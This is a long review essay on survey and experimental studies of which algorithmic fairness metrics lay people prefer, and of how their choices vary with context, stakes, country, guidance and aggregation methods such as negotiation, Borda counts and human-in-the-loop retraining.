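Someone who picks one of four metrics at random three times has a 6% chance of picking the same one each time (4 × (1/4)³). Counting "adopt a different rule" as a fifth option lowers this to 4%. Chance agreement is higher when one option is popular, but only 9% if 40% of answers go to one metric and 20% to each of the other three. Many people therefore do carry a preference from one decision to the next.

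However, the same figures mean that 60% to 70% of people switched at least once, which is hard to call a small effect. Some of them probably switched because of the decision. In Japan, many chose "a different rule" for the art awards, apparently because they thought a pupil's parents should be irrelevant, which is an objection to the feature as much as a response to the setting.

Other switches are harder to interpret. Sasaki and colleagues expected similar answers for hiring and staff awards, since both concern men and women at work, but answers for these two matched no more often than for other pairs. Perhaps some people want a correction only where women have lower sales than men. The wording may also have affected the answers. For the art awards, the questionnaire describes the equal-numbers option as selecting "an equal number of students according to the ratio" of the two groups, which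 could also mean demographic parity.

Judgements about features seem to follow a more stable pattern. In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach (2021) surveyed 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers about six kinds of decision: bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance rates, loans and unemployment aid. Each worker considered one kind of decision and rated whether it was fair to use certain features and whether each feature had properties such as relevance, reliability and privacy.

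Albach and James Wright then trained a program to predict the fairness ratings from the properties. When they trained it on one kind of decision and tested it on another, it was right about 80% of the time. The best single predictor was usually whether people thought the feature made decisions more accurate.

The link between a feature's properties and its perceived fairness carried over between contexts, but the features people accept can still differ. For example, someone may accept the use of age in a hospital but not in a bank because they think it predicts illness but not repayment.

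People might switch metrics in the same way. For example, someone who trusts loan repayment records but not arrest records could choose equal opportunity for loans and demographic parity for policing without contradicting themselves. Albach asked only about features, though, so this explanation for choices of metric is still a guess.

### The stakes

People might reasonably want groups to share the most serious kind of mistake equally. They would then choose a metric based on missed cases when a miss can kill, and one based on false alarms when a false alarm does more harm. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024) tested this idea in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?* with 213 Americans, about half of them white. Each person considered one of three systems and afterwards rated how serious its mistakes would be. The table shows the average ratings for the person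 concerned, where 0 is low and 2 is high.

| System | False positive | Rating | False negative | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who needs intensive care | A patient gets a bed they don't need | 1.06 | A patient who needs a bed is missed | 1.89 |
| Face recognition for medical devices | An outsider gets access | 1.74 | A staff member is locked out | 1.09 |
| Detecting fraud in rent payments | A valid payment is blocked | 1.31 | A fraudulent payment goes through | 1.38 |

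Before giving these ratings, participants compared two models. One had equal false discovery rates, meaning that the same share of its positive predictions were wrong in each group. The other satisfied demographic parity, meaning that it selected the same share of each group. In one version of the intensive care example, the first model selected 41% of white patients and 65% of other patients, and 35% of its selections in each group were wrong. The second selected 53% of each group, but 24% of its selections were wrong among white patients and 45% among other patients.

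Participants then compared their preferred model with a third, which had equal false omission rates. That is, among the people the model did not pick out, it was wrong about the same share in each group.

People could clearly tell more serious mistakes from less serious ones, but their choices of model barely reflected this. Their preferences between the first two models did not differ significantly across the three systems (p = 0.083). With 213 people, that p-value means differences between the systems explained about 2% of the variation in answers. The correlations between risk ratings and preferences ranged from −0.15 to 0.08, and none was significant.

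White participants, and those who expected such a system to treat them better than average, did lean more towards equal false discovery rates for intensive care and more towards demographic parity for fraud. But Haider and colleagues ran 18 such subgroup tests and found four significant differences, when about one would be expected by chance. Only the result for people who considered themselves advantaged (p = 0.001) would survive a standard correction for the number of tests. That result also doesn't fit the theory, under which intensive care should have drawn people towards a metric based on missed patients.

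The experiment is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. The analysis of risk ratings seems to leave out almost half of the 213 participants, because the published averages and p-values fit a sample of about 118. Only about 57 of those 118 chose between equal false discovery rates and equal false omission rates, the choice that tests the theory most directly. The correlation among them was −0.15, in the predicted direction, but with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.11.

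The metrics also fit the theory badly. A person who worries about missed patients would naturally ask what share of the patients who need intensive care the model misses. The false omission rate measures something else, the share of patients turned away by the model who need intensive care, and the two shares can be very different. In the loan example, the model refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, but its false omission rate is 25% in group A (12 of 48 refusals) and 9% in group B (6 of 69). Equal opportunity compares groups on the first share, which is the more natural comparison, but participants could not choose it.

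In *Understanding Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Kecki and Said (2024) gave the same 131 people a high-stakes and a low-stakes scenario. They recruited the participants, most of whom lived in Sweden, through social media. In the high-stakes scenario, a hospital system identified patients who might need intensive care within six hours. In the low-stakes scenario, it suggested blood tests for possible vitamin deficiencies. The most popular metric was equalized odds for intensive care (34%) and equal accuracy for the blood tests (35%).

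This looks like an effect of stakes, but Kecki and Said don't report a significance test or how many individuals changed their answer. They also describe equalized odds only for patients who need the transfer, so people who chose it were actually choosing equal opportunity. Kecki and Said instead stress that most people preferred metrics that account for accuracy over demographic parity in both scenarios.

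Stakes may matter more for how much equality people will give up to gain accuracy than for which rates they think should be equal. Srivastava and colleagues found that people gave accuracy more weight when the stakes were high. Kecki and Said also cite a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, in which people favoured efficiency when lives were at risk and equality when the resource was money.

### The country

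In the survey by Sasaki and colleagues, the most popular metric was equalized odds in China, equal numbers in France, and equal opportunity in Japan and the United States. Choices differed more by country than by gender or religion. People of the same religion in different countries often disagreed, while religious and non-religious people in the same country gave similar answers. Japan and the United States were the most alike, although the researchers had expected Japan to resemble China and France to resemble the United States.

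The French result is the most striking but also the least secure. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French people are used to policies that aim for balanced numbers of men and women at work. But when participants rated each metric separately, the French agreed with all four about equally. If they especially favored equal numbers, they should have rated that metric higher. Equal numbers was also the first option and the easiest to understand, and many French participants may have passed the comprehension check by guessing.

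The samples also differed in education. In China, 69% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42% in France, 30% in the United States and 27% in Japan. Equal numbers was especially popular among people who hadn't finished high school and those who had studied beyond high school but had no degree. Education can't explain all the differences between countries, since the Japanese sample had the smallest share of graduates and still preferred equal opportunity. But comparing people with the same education and comprehension scores would test national differences much better.

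### The information people see

People may judge a gap between two groups differently when the groups are Black and white than when they are unidentified. In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) asked 480 Americans to rate ways of ranking eight students for scholarships, from $8,000 for first place down to $1,000 for last. Participants saw each student's grade and group. Half saw Black and white groups, and the rest saw purple and yellow ones. In most versions one group had the higher grades, and each participant also saw these versions with the two groups swapped.

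The researchers built the rankings using two metrics, both related to demographic parity. One measures whether each group has its proportional share of the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on, with the top places counting most. The other pairs each student with every student from the other group and compares how often each group ranks higher.

Grades mattered far more to participants than either metric. When all four students in one group had higher grades than all four in the other, ranking by grade gave $26,000 to the higher-graded group and $10,000 to the other. This was completely unfair by both metrics, but participants rated it as one of the fairest rankings. They generally preferred rankings that did well on the first metric to those that did well on the second. Alkhathlan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the preferred rankings being closer to the order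 of grades, so the preference is weak evidence about the metrics themselves.

The study consisted of 12 experiments with 40 people each, six using race to distinguish the two groups and six using colours. Swapping the groups affected ratings in five of the race experiments and none of the colour experiments. The effect was concentrated in a few rankings. In one, six students with higher grades took the top six places, and two with lower grades came last. When the six were Black, 92% of participants rated the ranking positively, compared with 70% when they were white.

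In another, the ranking moved students with lower grades up. Only 5% rated it positively when those students were white, compared with 18% when they were Black. Both differences suggest slightly more tolerance for rankings that favour Black students, perhaps because participants know about past discrimination, which purple students have not faced.

Participants also generally found the rankings fairer when all the grades were between 90 and 100 than when they ranged from 60 to 100. Many asked for information they didn't have, such as the students' family circumstances. A researcher can therefore affect the result by adding or leaving out such details, even if the question stays the same.

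Participants in this study did not choose a metric, though. Eight named students in a ranking are also easier to judge one by one than a model's decisions about 200 borrowers. Participants might have relied less on individual grades if they had seen only the totals for each group.

### Guidance and the list of options

In an experiment by Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), guidance seemed to change which metric people chose. In Zurich, 109 students of science and technical subjects considered an agency that offers job coaching to unemployed people if a model predicts that coaching will help them find work. The model selected 88% of white job seekers and 67% of Black ones.

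One half of the participants chose directly from four ways of comparing the groups:

- **Accuracy:** the share of people about whom the model is right.
- **Demographic parity:** the share who get coaching.
- **Equal opportunity:** the share who get coaching among those whom it would help find a job.
- **Successful placements:** the share of all job seekers who get coaching and find a job.

The other half answered two questions instead, similar to some in the FairnessLab tool. The first was who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone the model is right about. The second was whether to compare the average benefit for all job seekers or only for those whom coaching would help find work. Each combination of answers leads to one of the four metrics. For example, someone who thinks all coaching is beneficial and all job seekers have an equal claim to it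 ends up with demographic parity.

The table gives the number of people who ended up with each metric. The last column shows the numbers expected if everyone in the guided group had answered both questions at random.

| Metric | No guidance (54 people) | Guidance (55 people) | Guidance, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Demographic parity | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 | 28 |
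| Successful placements | 4 | 10 | 9 |

The two groups clearly differ, as chance alone would produce such a large difference with a probability of only about 0.002. The main change was from accuracy to equal opportunity. The rise in successful placements, which Kandul and colleagues emphasise, was from 4 of 54 people to 10 of 55. That gives a z-score of about 1.7, which is not statistically significant, although they report 3.28.

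Guidance may not have caused that change, because the options changed as well. Anyone who answered the second question by choosing only the people whom coaching would help ended up with equal opportunity, whatever they had said about benefits. Random answers would therefore lead to equal opportunity half the time, versus a quarter of the time in the other group. Kandul and colleagues found no significant difference between the guided group's choices and this random pattern (p = 0.64).

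The students may still have thought carefully and disagreed in a way that happened to look random. A researcher could separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of the list of options by asking people the two questions about benefits and then letting them choose freely from all four metrics.

The choice of metric also affected how fair people thought the model was. All participants judged the same decisions by the agency. They calculated their chosen metric for each group and then rated the fairness of the decisions from 1 to 7. Those who chose accuracy found a gap of five percentage points and gave an average rating of 4.2. Those who chose successful placements found a gap of 23 points and gave an average rating of 2.5. Average ratings did not differ significantly between guided and unguided participants, but an organisation that wanted its model to look fair could steer people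 towards a metric with a small gap.

### Real and imagined consequences

All these participants judged imaginary cases. Peng and colleagues designed their experiment to test how much that matters. They planned to have 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers transcribe handwriting for an hour and then choose between pairs of bonus schemes, with real payments at stake for half of them. Half of each group would also see how the schemes would distribute the money, so the experiment could separate the effect of real consequences from the effect of better information.

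Pay schemes closely parallel fairness metrics. Equal average pay for two groups corresponds to demographic parity, and equal pay for equal work corresponds to equal opportunity. Requiring people with the same pay to have done the same amount of work corresponds to the outcome test.

The paper is a proposal and contains no results. Real and imaginary votes could also differ for more than one reason. People may think harder when money is involved, but they may also vote for whatever pays them most. A worker who transcribed slowly but accurately has an obvious reason to prefer a bonus for quality. Loan applicants would also be tempted to vote in their own interest if a bank let them choose its metric, so a vote with real consequences might be the more realistic test for them.

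### The demographic parity puzzle

Support for demographic parity depends heavily on how researchers look for it.

| Study | Decision | What participants did | Support for demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Crime, skin cancer | Named the more discriminatory of two algorithms | Fitted 80% and 73% of participants |
| Cheng and colleagues | Child protection | Judged each criterion separately | 43% of answers |
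| Kandul and colleagues | Job coaching | Chose one of four metrics, without guidance | 26% of participants |
| Harrison and colleagues | Bail | Chose between two models shown in charts | Lost to equal opportunity in one version, no clear winner in the other |
| Luo and colleagues | Credit | Chose from eight metrics or built their own | None of 128 pairs |

The kind of decision is unlikely to be the main cause. Srivastava and colleagues got similar results for crime and cancer, which have little in common. Bail decisions, like those in the crime scenario, depend on predictions about defendants, yet demographic parity did much worse in the bail experiment.

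The list of options probably matters more. Srivastava's first list had only four metrics, all comparing groups. More than half of the pairs in the credit-rating study used counterfactual fairness, consistency or conditional statistical parity, none of which was an option in Srivastava's study. Someone who wants the bank to ignore gender, or to approve men and women with similar savings equally often, might appear to support demographic parity when the alternatives all concern errors. With four options, 26% of the unguided students in Zurich chose demographic parity, which is about what random choice would produce.

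Explanations may also reduce support for demographic parity, as the comprehension surveys by Saha and colleagues suggest. Participants in the credit-rating study read about each metric's limitations, and an obvious limitation of demographic parity is that it ignores whether applicants can repay. Srivastava's participants saw no definitions, but demographic parity fitted most people's choices about crime even when the researchers calculated the disparities for them, so a lack of explanation can't fully account for their support.

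The most important difference may be between comparing algorithms and setting a standard. Suppose a woman thinks a gap of ten percentage points in predictions of reoffending is justified because the groups differ by that much. A researcher shows her two algorithms, with gaps of 20 and 40 points, and asks which is more discriminatory. She picks the one with the larger gap, as she does in every test where both gaps are above ten points. Her answers fit demographic parity perfectly, but she would reject it as a standard because it requires a gap of zero.

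The credit data may have pushed the result the other way. Approval rates for men and women in the test data were only two percentage points apart, so enforcing demographic parity would have changed little, at least for gender. Participants might have shown more interest in demographic parity if they had seen one group receive half as many loans as another.

The method and the list of options are therefore the most likely causes, with some contribution from the explanations people read. A researcher could check this by giving the same people both tasks, with the same cases and the same list of metrics. If demographic parity fitted most people's comparisons but few chose it as a rule, the method would be responsible. The list of options would be responsible if demographic parity did well in both tasks until the researcher added conditional statistical parity and the flip test.

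### Telling a change of mind from noise

None of the studies described here asked anyone to choose a metric for the same case twice, so researchers can't tell how many of the people who switched metrics between contexts were responding to the context and how many would have chosen differently anyway.

The American results in the survey by Sasaki and colleagues show how serious the problem is. Suppose the kind of decision has no influence on participants' answers. Each participant has one favourite metric for all three decisions but chooses it only 67% of the time. Otherwise, they pick one of the other four options at random because they are tired or have misread something.

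| | Imaginary participants | Actual American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for all three decisions | 30% | 30% |
| Same answer for any two decisions | 48% | 44% to 51% |
| Three different answers | 18% | 19% |

Random slips could thus produce almost exactly the amount of switching that Sasaki and colleagues found. But slips can't be the only cause. If they were, each metric would be about equally popular for all three decisions, and in China the most popular metric changed from one decision to another. Still, the fact that 70% of Americans switched at least once is not evidence that 70% of Americans think different decisions call for different metrics.

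Studies that give each context to different people, as Haider and colleagues did, avoid part of this problem. Random slips tend to even out in a large group, so a clear difference between groups is good evidence that context matters. But these studies can't show how many individuals would switch. If half the participants switched from equal opportunity to demographic parity and the other half switched the opposite way, the totals would stay the same.

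A better design would ask people about hiring, then a week or two later ask some of them about hiring again and the rest about staff awards. Suppose 50% of those asked about staff awards gave the same answer as before. If 52% of those asked about hiring again repeated their answer, switching from hiring to staff awards would have made almost no difference. If 80% did, the switch would have changed the answers of a substantial minority. The gap between sessions should be long enough for people to forget their first answer, since someone who remembers it may repeat it to appear consistent.

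People sometimes change their minds about fairness without having made a mistake or faced a new setting. Peng and colleagues cite work by Andreoni and co-authors (2018) suggesting that the same person may prefer equal chances at one point and equal outcomes at another. A researcher who repeated a question without asking for reasons would count this as inconsistency. The credit-rating study recorded people's reasons, and participants who wanted to remove the influence of age but compare foreign workers with natives were probably not just guessing. If they gave the same reasons again two weeks later, a bank could be more confident in using a different metric for each feature.

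## From many people's choices to one system

A bank can ask every applicant what fairness means to them, but it has to decide their loans with one model. Suppose half the applicants want the model to ignore age, and the other half want young and old people with similar jobs to have the same chance of approval. The bank could ask the two sides to negotiate, or it could count votes. Either way, someone has to turn the result into instructions a program can follow.

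### Eighteen rankings

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues tried negotiation. They first met 18 people individually for an hour each. Participants explored the metrics in the FEE interface, then ranked their top three for a credit model. In the table's points column, a first place counts for three points, a second for two and a third for one.

| Metric | First choices | Times in the top three | Points |
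|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 15 | 36 |
| Consistency | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Equal opportunity and equalized odds each received one first choice. Two participants ranked consistency and counterfactual fairness joint first, so the first choices total more than 18.

The winner depends on whether the bank asks people to choose a metric or a category. Conditional statistical parity wins if they choose a metric, because supporters of individual fairness divide their votes between two metrics. Individual fairness is the most popular category, since nine people put an individual metric first, while seven wanted a group metric applied to subgroups such as young women and two wanted a group metric applied to one feature at a time. The participants were therefore evenly divided, nine to nine, between comparing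 individuals and comparing groups.

Their thresholds varied just as much. The largest gap between groups that people would accept ranged from 0% to 30%, with an average of 9.3%. The average for subgroups was 13%, and one participant said that considering more factors calls for more leeway. Only two people gave the same figures for groups, subgroups and individuals. An average doesn't settle these differences, because nine of the 18 participants said they couldn't accept a gap as large as 9%.

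### Three negotiations

Luo and colleagues then formed three teams of six, putting people with similar rankings in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. Each team had an hour to agree on a metric, which every member had to approve. The researchers stayed out of the discussion.

Team 1 began with majority votes. It chose subgroups over single features, dropped the three least popular metrics, and narrowed the list to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. The members then split three to three. One objected that group metrics could favour one of two people with the same income because of that person's group. Another thought that choosing individual fairness would be selfish. They settled on conditional statistical parity as the main test and kept counterfactual fairness for anyone who complained, "to judge him a second time".

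In Team 2, everyone defended their own top three and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed, because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then suggested conditional statistical parity followed by an individual metric. This member had not ranked it and had objected to conditional statistical parity in the individual session because age can affect employment and credit history. Five people wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric. The sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

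A few people did most of the talking in Team 3's debate. A supporter of counterfactual fairness argued that the model should eliminate bias before it considers employment, and the others came to agree. The team ranked counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second, the opposite of the other two teams. Attendance may have affected the result, since supporters of counterfactual fairness outnumbered the other side three to two, and the team's sixth member, who had ranked conditional statistical parity first, missed the session.

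Luo and colleagues conclude that people without AI training can reach a consensus on their own. Within an hour, they can find a formula that everyone will approve. But requiring unanimity encourages people to add metrics instead of choosing between them, because a longer list has no drawback for the team during the session.

### What the hybrids leave open

The longer list causes problems for the bank later. Suppose 100 applicants under 25 and 100 older ones all have steady jobs, and the bank's usual cut-off would approve 60 of the younger applicants and 80 of the older ones. Following Team 1, the bank lowers the cut-off for younger applicants until it approves 80 of them too. Ten of the 20 older people it refuses have scores between the two cut-offs. They complain, and their complaint is valid under the flip test, because each would have got the loan at 24. If the bank gives them their loans,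 it will have approved 90 older applicants and 80 younger ones, which brings back half of the original gap.

Under Team 3's agreement, the bank could not have used separate cut-offs. It would have had to narrow the gap by changing how it treats everyone, for instance by giving less weight to time in a job. The two agreements contain the same metrics but lead to different loans. They differ on the point that divided the participants, so for this bank the hybrids leave that disagreement unresolved.

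Other banks might never face it. In the prototype for the later credit-rating study, approval rates for men and women with similar employment differed by at most six percentage points. If changing the applicant's gender also changed few decisions, a model like that would pass both tests at a 10% threshold, and the order of the metrics wouldn't matter.

Team 1's arrangement is also practical, because a bank can compare groups before it launches a model but can respond to complaints only afterwards. The bank would still need a rule for cases where handling complaints undoes the result of the group test. The agreements Luo and colleagues report don't include thresholds or specify which legitimate features to use. The choice of features can change the result, because a model can pass when the test compares people with similar jobs and fail when it compares people with similar savings.

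### Counting votes

The simplest alternative to negotiation is to take the most common choice. In the credit-rating study, 18 people chose a metric for foreign-worker status, and the most common choice was equalized odds, which five of them picked. A bank that adopted it for that reason would overrule the other 13.

A Borda count uses more of each person's ranking by giving points for every place. Luo and colleagues had one ready in case a team failed to agree. It would have broken the deadlock in Team 1, whose members (here A to F) had submitted these rankings:

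| Member | First (3 points) | Second (2 points) | Third (1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Conditional statistical parity | Consistency | Equal opportunity |
| B | Conditional statistical parity | Counterfactual fairness | Demographic parity |
| C | Counterfactual fairness | Consistency | Conditional statistical parity |
| D | Equal opportunity | Conditional statistical parity | Equalized odds |
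| E | Counterfactual fairness | Conditional statistical parity | Equalized odds |
| F | Consistency | Outcome test | Equal opportunity |

Conditional statistical parity wins with 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 11 points, ahead of counterfactual fairness with 8 and consistency with 7. It is acceptable to five of the six people, and this broad acceptance is the method's main attraction. The winning metric isn't on F's list, so F gets nothing they chose.

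With this method, stakeholders can also help their preferred metric by leaving a rival off their lists. C and E both preferred counterfactual fairness but together gave conditional statistical parity three points. If they had left it off, the two metrics would have tied at 8.

Conditional statistical parity would have won a Borda count in the other teams too. In Team 3, it had 10 points from the five people who attended, compared with 6 for counterfactual fairness, yet the team ranked counterfactual fairness first after its debate. Good arguments may have changed people's minds, or people may have given in to the most forceful speakers. A second private ranking after the session would help show which happened.

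Whoever writes the list of metrics can also affect how clearly one of them wins. Across all 18 participants, conditional statistical parity scored 37 points, 13 more than the next metric. If the researchers had combined consistency and counterfactual fairness into a single option called "individual fairness", the same preferences would have given that option 36 points.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) uses school assignment to argue that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. A family can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to say that all five are bad. Similarly, people voting on fairness metrics can't use their vote to say that they don't want a model at all.

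### Models that vote

People can also vote on decisions without agreeing on a metric. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Someone has to decide which organisation receives each donation. Sending food where the need is greatest may mean a long drive for a volunteer, so fairness can conflict with efficiency.

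Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build the system:

1. Each participant creates a computer model of their own priorities.
2. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients.
3. A Borda count combines the rankings.
4. The staff member in charge sees the recommendations, with an explanation.

Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they considered the combined algorithm fair. In tests on past donations, it distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how managers made decisions.

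This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people's views can produce a working algorithm. The participants had a real stake in the service, and the researchers compared the results with what staff had done. However, the system has no stated standard that an outsider could check. The organisation must also decide how many votes each group gets. If volunteers outnumber recipients, short drives will probably count for more.

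The method would be less suitable for a loan classifier, because with only two options, approve and refuse, a Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose 60% of the personal models give more weight to savings and 40% give more weight to steady work. Whenever the two groups disagree about an applicant, the system follows the 60%. When a donation has a dozen possible recipients, the minority's second and third choices can still affect the result.

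### Who gets outvoted

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to minority views when a program learns from many people's judgements. They recruited 1,000 people online and showed them pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, such as one about women and one about men. Participants said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the two. This question applies individual fairness to text. The researchers chose pairs that had divided people in an earlier study.

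Answers differed by age, politics and education. For example, the odds that people with only a high school education would accept different treatment were about 0.8 times the odds for people with a degree.

Lerner and colleagues then added the earlier study's data and trained models to predict the judgements. Most of the earlier participants had said what they thought the average American would answer, so the models predicted those guesses, not people's own views. The combined data came from about 2,160 people aged 38 or over and 440 younger people. The researchers compared a pooled model, in which every answer counts equally, with an ensemble, in which separate models for women, men, Democrats and so on each get one vote. The table shows how well the two predicted each group's answers, on a scale where random guessing scores 50%.

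| Group | Pooled model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63% | 68% |
| Non-white | 57% | 61% |
| 38 and over | 61% | 66% |
| Under 38 | 56% | 56% |

The ensemble was significantly better than the pooled model for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and the pooled model was not significantly better for any. Younger people, who were outnumbered five to one by older people, gained nothing from the ensemble. A model trained only on a group's own answers did not always predict that group best. For non-white participants, the model trained on white participants' answers scored 58%, while their own group's model scored 56%, perhaps partly because the smaller group supplied less training data.

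Giving each group an equal vote can help, but an organisation would need to check the results for each group separately, which it can do only for groups it has asked. The participants in *EARN Fairness* were all between 18 and 47, so no voting rule could have represented older borrowers.

### Building the criteria into a model

Once people have agreed on criteria, a developer can use them in several ways. E is the model's error rate, and g₁ and g₂ measure how far the model departs from two fairness criteria.

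- **Constraints:** make E as small as possible while keeping g₁ ≤ t₁ and g₂ ≤ t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the fairness thresholds.
- **Weights:** make E + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ as small as possible, where λ₁ and λ₂ say how much each criterion matters.
- **Order of priority:** find the models with the smallest g₁, then use g₂ to choose among them, and then E.

Suppose a bank has three candidate models:

| Model | Errors | Gap in conditional statistical parity | Decisions that fail the flip test |
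|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18% | 12 points | 2% |
| Y | 20% | 4 points | 9% |
| Z | 24% | 6 points | 4% |

Thresholds of 10 points and 8% allow only Z, and thresholds of 5 points and 5% allow none of the three. With both weights set to 1, the totals for X, Y and Z are 32, 33 and 34, so the bank chooses X, which has the lowest total. If the bank doubles the weights, the totals become 46, 46 and 44, and it chooses Z. An order of priority that starts with conditional statistical parity, as in Teams 1 and 2, leads to Y, while Team 3's order leads to X.

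Each method has a different drawback. Weights let a large improvement on one criterion make up for a failure on another, so people who consider a 12-point gap intolerable could still end up with X. Constraints prevent that but may leave no usable model. Under a strict order of priority, the second criterion matters only when models tie on the first, so its supporters have almost no influence. The bank could give them more influence by first accepting every model with a gap of 10 points or less and then choosing the one with the fewest flip-test failures, which is Z.

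Multi-objective optimisation postpones the choice of weights or thresholds. A program generates many models and keeps only the Pareto-optimal ones, discarding any model that another beats on at least one measure without doing worse on the rest. It would keep X, Y and Z, because each beats both of the others on at least one measure. Someone still has to choose among the remaining models, and people whose criterion wasn't among the measures have no influence on which models remain.

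Luo and colleagues suggest that teams that can't agree could, as a last resort, optimise across everyone's metrics, giving more weight to the popular ones. But they warn that this treats a partly social problem as a technical one.

### Retraining on people's complaints

A developer can also skip the metrics and train the model directly on people's judgements of individual cases. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) did this in two studies of loan decisions, with a larger and more complex model than those in *EARN Fairness*.

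In the first study, 58 lay people had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 applications. They marked decisions as fair or unfair and could change how much weight the model gave each feature. When someone marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed it and added the case to the training data. A rejected applicant, for instance, was added as someone who should get a loan. The researchers retrained the model after the study, so participants never saw the effect of their feedback.

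In the second study, 66 people worked with 100 applications and could mark decisions only as unfair. After each piece of feedback, the program retrained a personal copy of the model and showed how two group metrics had changed. Participants could undo their last step. Afterwards, the researchers trained a shared model on everyone's feedback.

The table shows the shared models. The last three columns give the lowest approval rate of any group divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates.

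| Shared model | Accuracy | Gender | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, before feedback | 66.6% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| With "unfair" labels | 65.0% | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| With all labels and weights | 65.5% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Study 2, before feedback | 69.9% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| With "unfair" labels | 69.2% | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| With "unfair" labels and weights | 68.0% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |

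Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every case. Some loss is expected, because the test counts a decision as wrong if it differs from the recorded outcome. The gains in fairness in the first study were also small. The clearest was in equal opportunity by marital status, where the gap fell from 23 points to 19. The ratio for age barely changed and stayed far below 0.8.

In the second study, where people could see the metrics, the shared model mostly became less equal. With labels and weights, the ratio for age dropped from 0.68 to 0.53, and the ratio for gender fell below 0.8. Taka and colleagues still conclude that feedback can improve fairness metrics, and it did for some metrics and features. On average, the personal models did better on age in the flip test and the gap in error rates, but their approval rates for different ages also moved further apart.

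Participants may not have been trying to equalise approval rates. Before the task, 31 of the 66 chose a statement close to counterfactual fairness as their idea of fairness, and 25 chose one about groups, but the screen showed only group metrics. In both studies, many people changed the weights on income, employment or property, which suggests they cared whether applicants could afford the loan. If older applicants tend to have more property and longer careers, putting more weight on these features would widen the gap between age groups.

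This makes bad feedback hard to identify. In the first study, about a quarter of participants made their personal model less equal by gender. Taka and colleagues consider ignoring people who consistently give poor feedback, but admit that what counts as poor depends on the metric. If a bank ignored everyone whose feedback widened the gender gap, it would be choosing demographic parity on their behalf.

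Pooling the feedback also amounts to an implicit vote. Many participants judged the same applications, since everyone saw them in the same order. If six people call a refusal unfair and four call it fair, the training data contain six copies of that case marked "approve" and four marked "refuse", and the model will lean towards approval. A personal model avoids this, but a bank can't let each applicant's own model decide their loan.

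### Public input to modelling choices

Simson and colleagues collected votes before anyone had built the health insurance model. Visitors to the music website could vote on up to eight choices. Four concerned the model itself, such as whether it should be simple or complex, and four concerned how to evaluate it. The researchers then trained all 16,352 models that the first four choices allowed.

The most popular model was the complex type, kept the data on every racial group, used all the features and left income as it was. It came close to the best available trade-offs between performance and fairness. This is encouraging but perhaps not surprising, because each of those choices lets the model use more information. The most popular evaluation method was also stricter than those in much published research, because it compared all racial groups separately, while researchers often merge the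 minorities into one group.

Voting was much less helpful for choosing a metric. Participants could compare groups either by true positive rates, as in equal opportunity, or by the share of positive predictions that are correct, as in the outcome test. They split almost exactly in half. A handful of people would have decided a majority vote, so the researchers reported both metrics.

Another result shows that following popular choices can be dangerous. About half of the participants wanted to train the model on data from every racial group, but the second most common answer was to use only data from white people. Simson and colleagues suspect that their introduction to the question influenced that answer. People were also somewhat more likely to include a group if they belonged to it, so the outcome of a vote depends partly on who votes.

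Simson and colleagues warn that majority votes can reinforce existing inequalities of power. They suggest letting the public rule options out and leaving developers to choose among the rest. This is easier for participants, who can recognise an unacceptable option without knowing which of the others is best. But the survey would need a different question, because someone who picks the outcome test as their favourite may still find equal opportunity acceptable.

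### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted residents about Smart Check, a model it intended to use to help staff decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a citizen council concerned with work and income gave valuable input on the algorithm's design and use. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry, *Researchworthiness*, also lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide.

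The city revised the model after tests showed it was biased, then piloted it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The article republished by the Pulitzer Center says the pilot found that the system was still not "fair and effective". The city abandoned it, and the register lists September 2023 as the end date.

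Consultation and careful testing therefore didn't produce a fair model. A model that meets a threshold on old cases can miss it on new ones, as expected from the sampling errors in the German Credit data. People who negotiate a threshold also need to agree on who will keep measuring it and what happens when the model fails. Amsterdam probably protected applicants more by running a pilot and being prepared to stop than it would have by choosing a better metric.

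*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation can cause "participation fatigue" when it brings no tangible results. Luo and colleagues propose moving the individual sessions online to reach hundreds or thousands of people, and having elected or chosen representatives negotiate. Participants in their study represented only themselves, so it is unclear whether representatives could compromise as easily.

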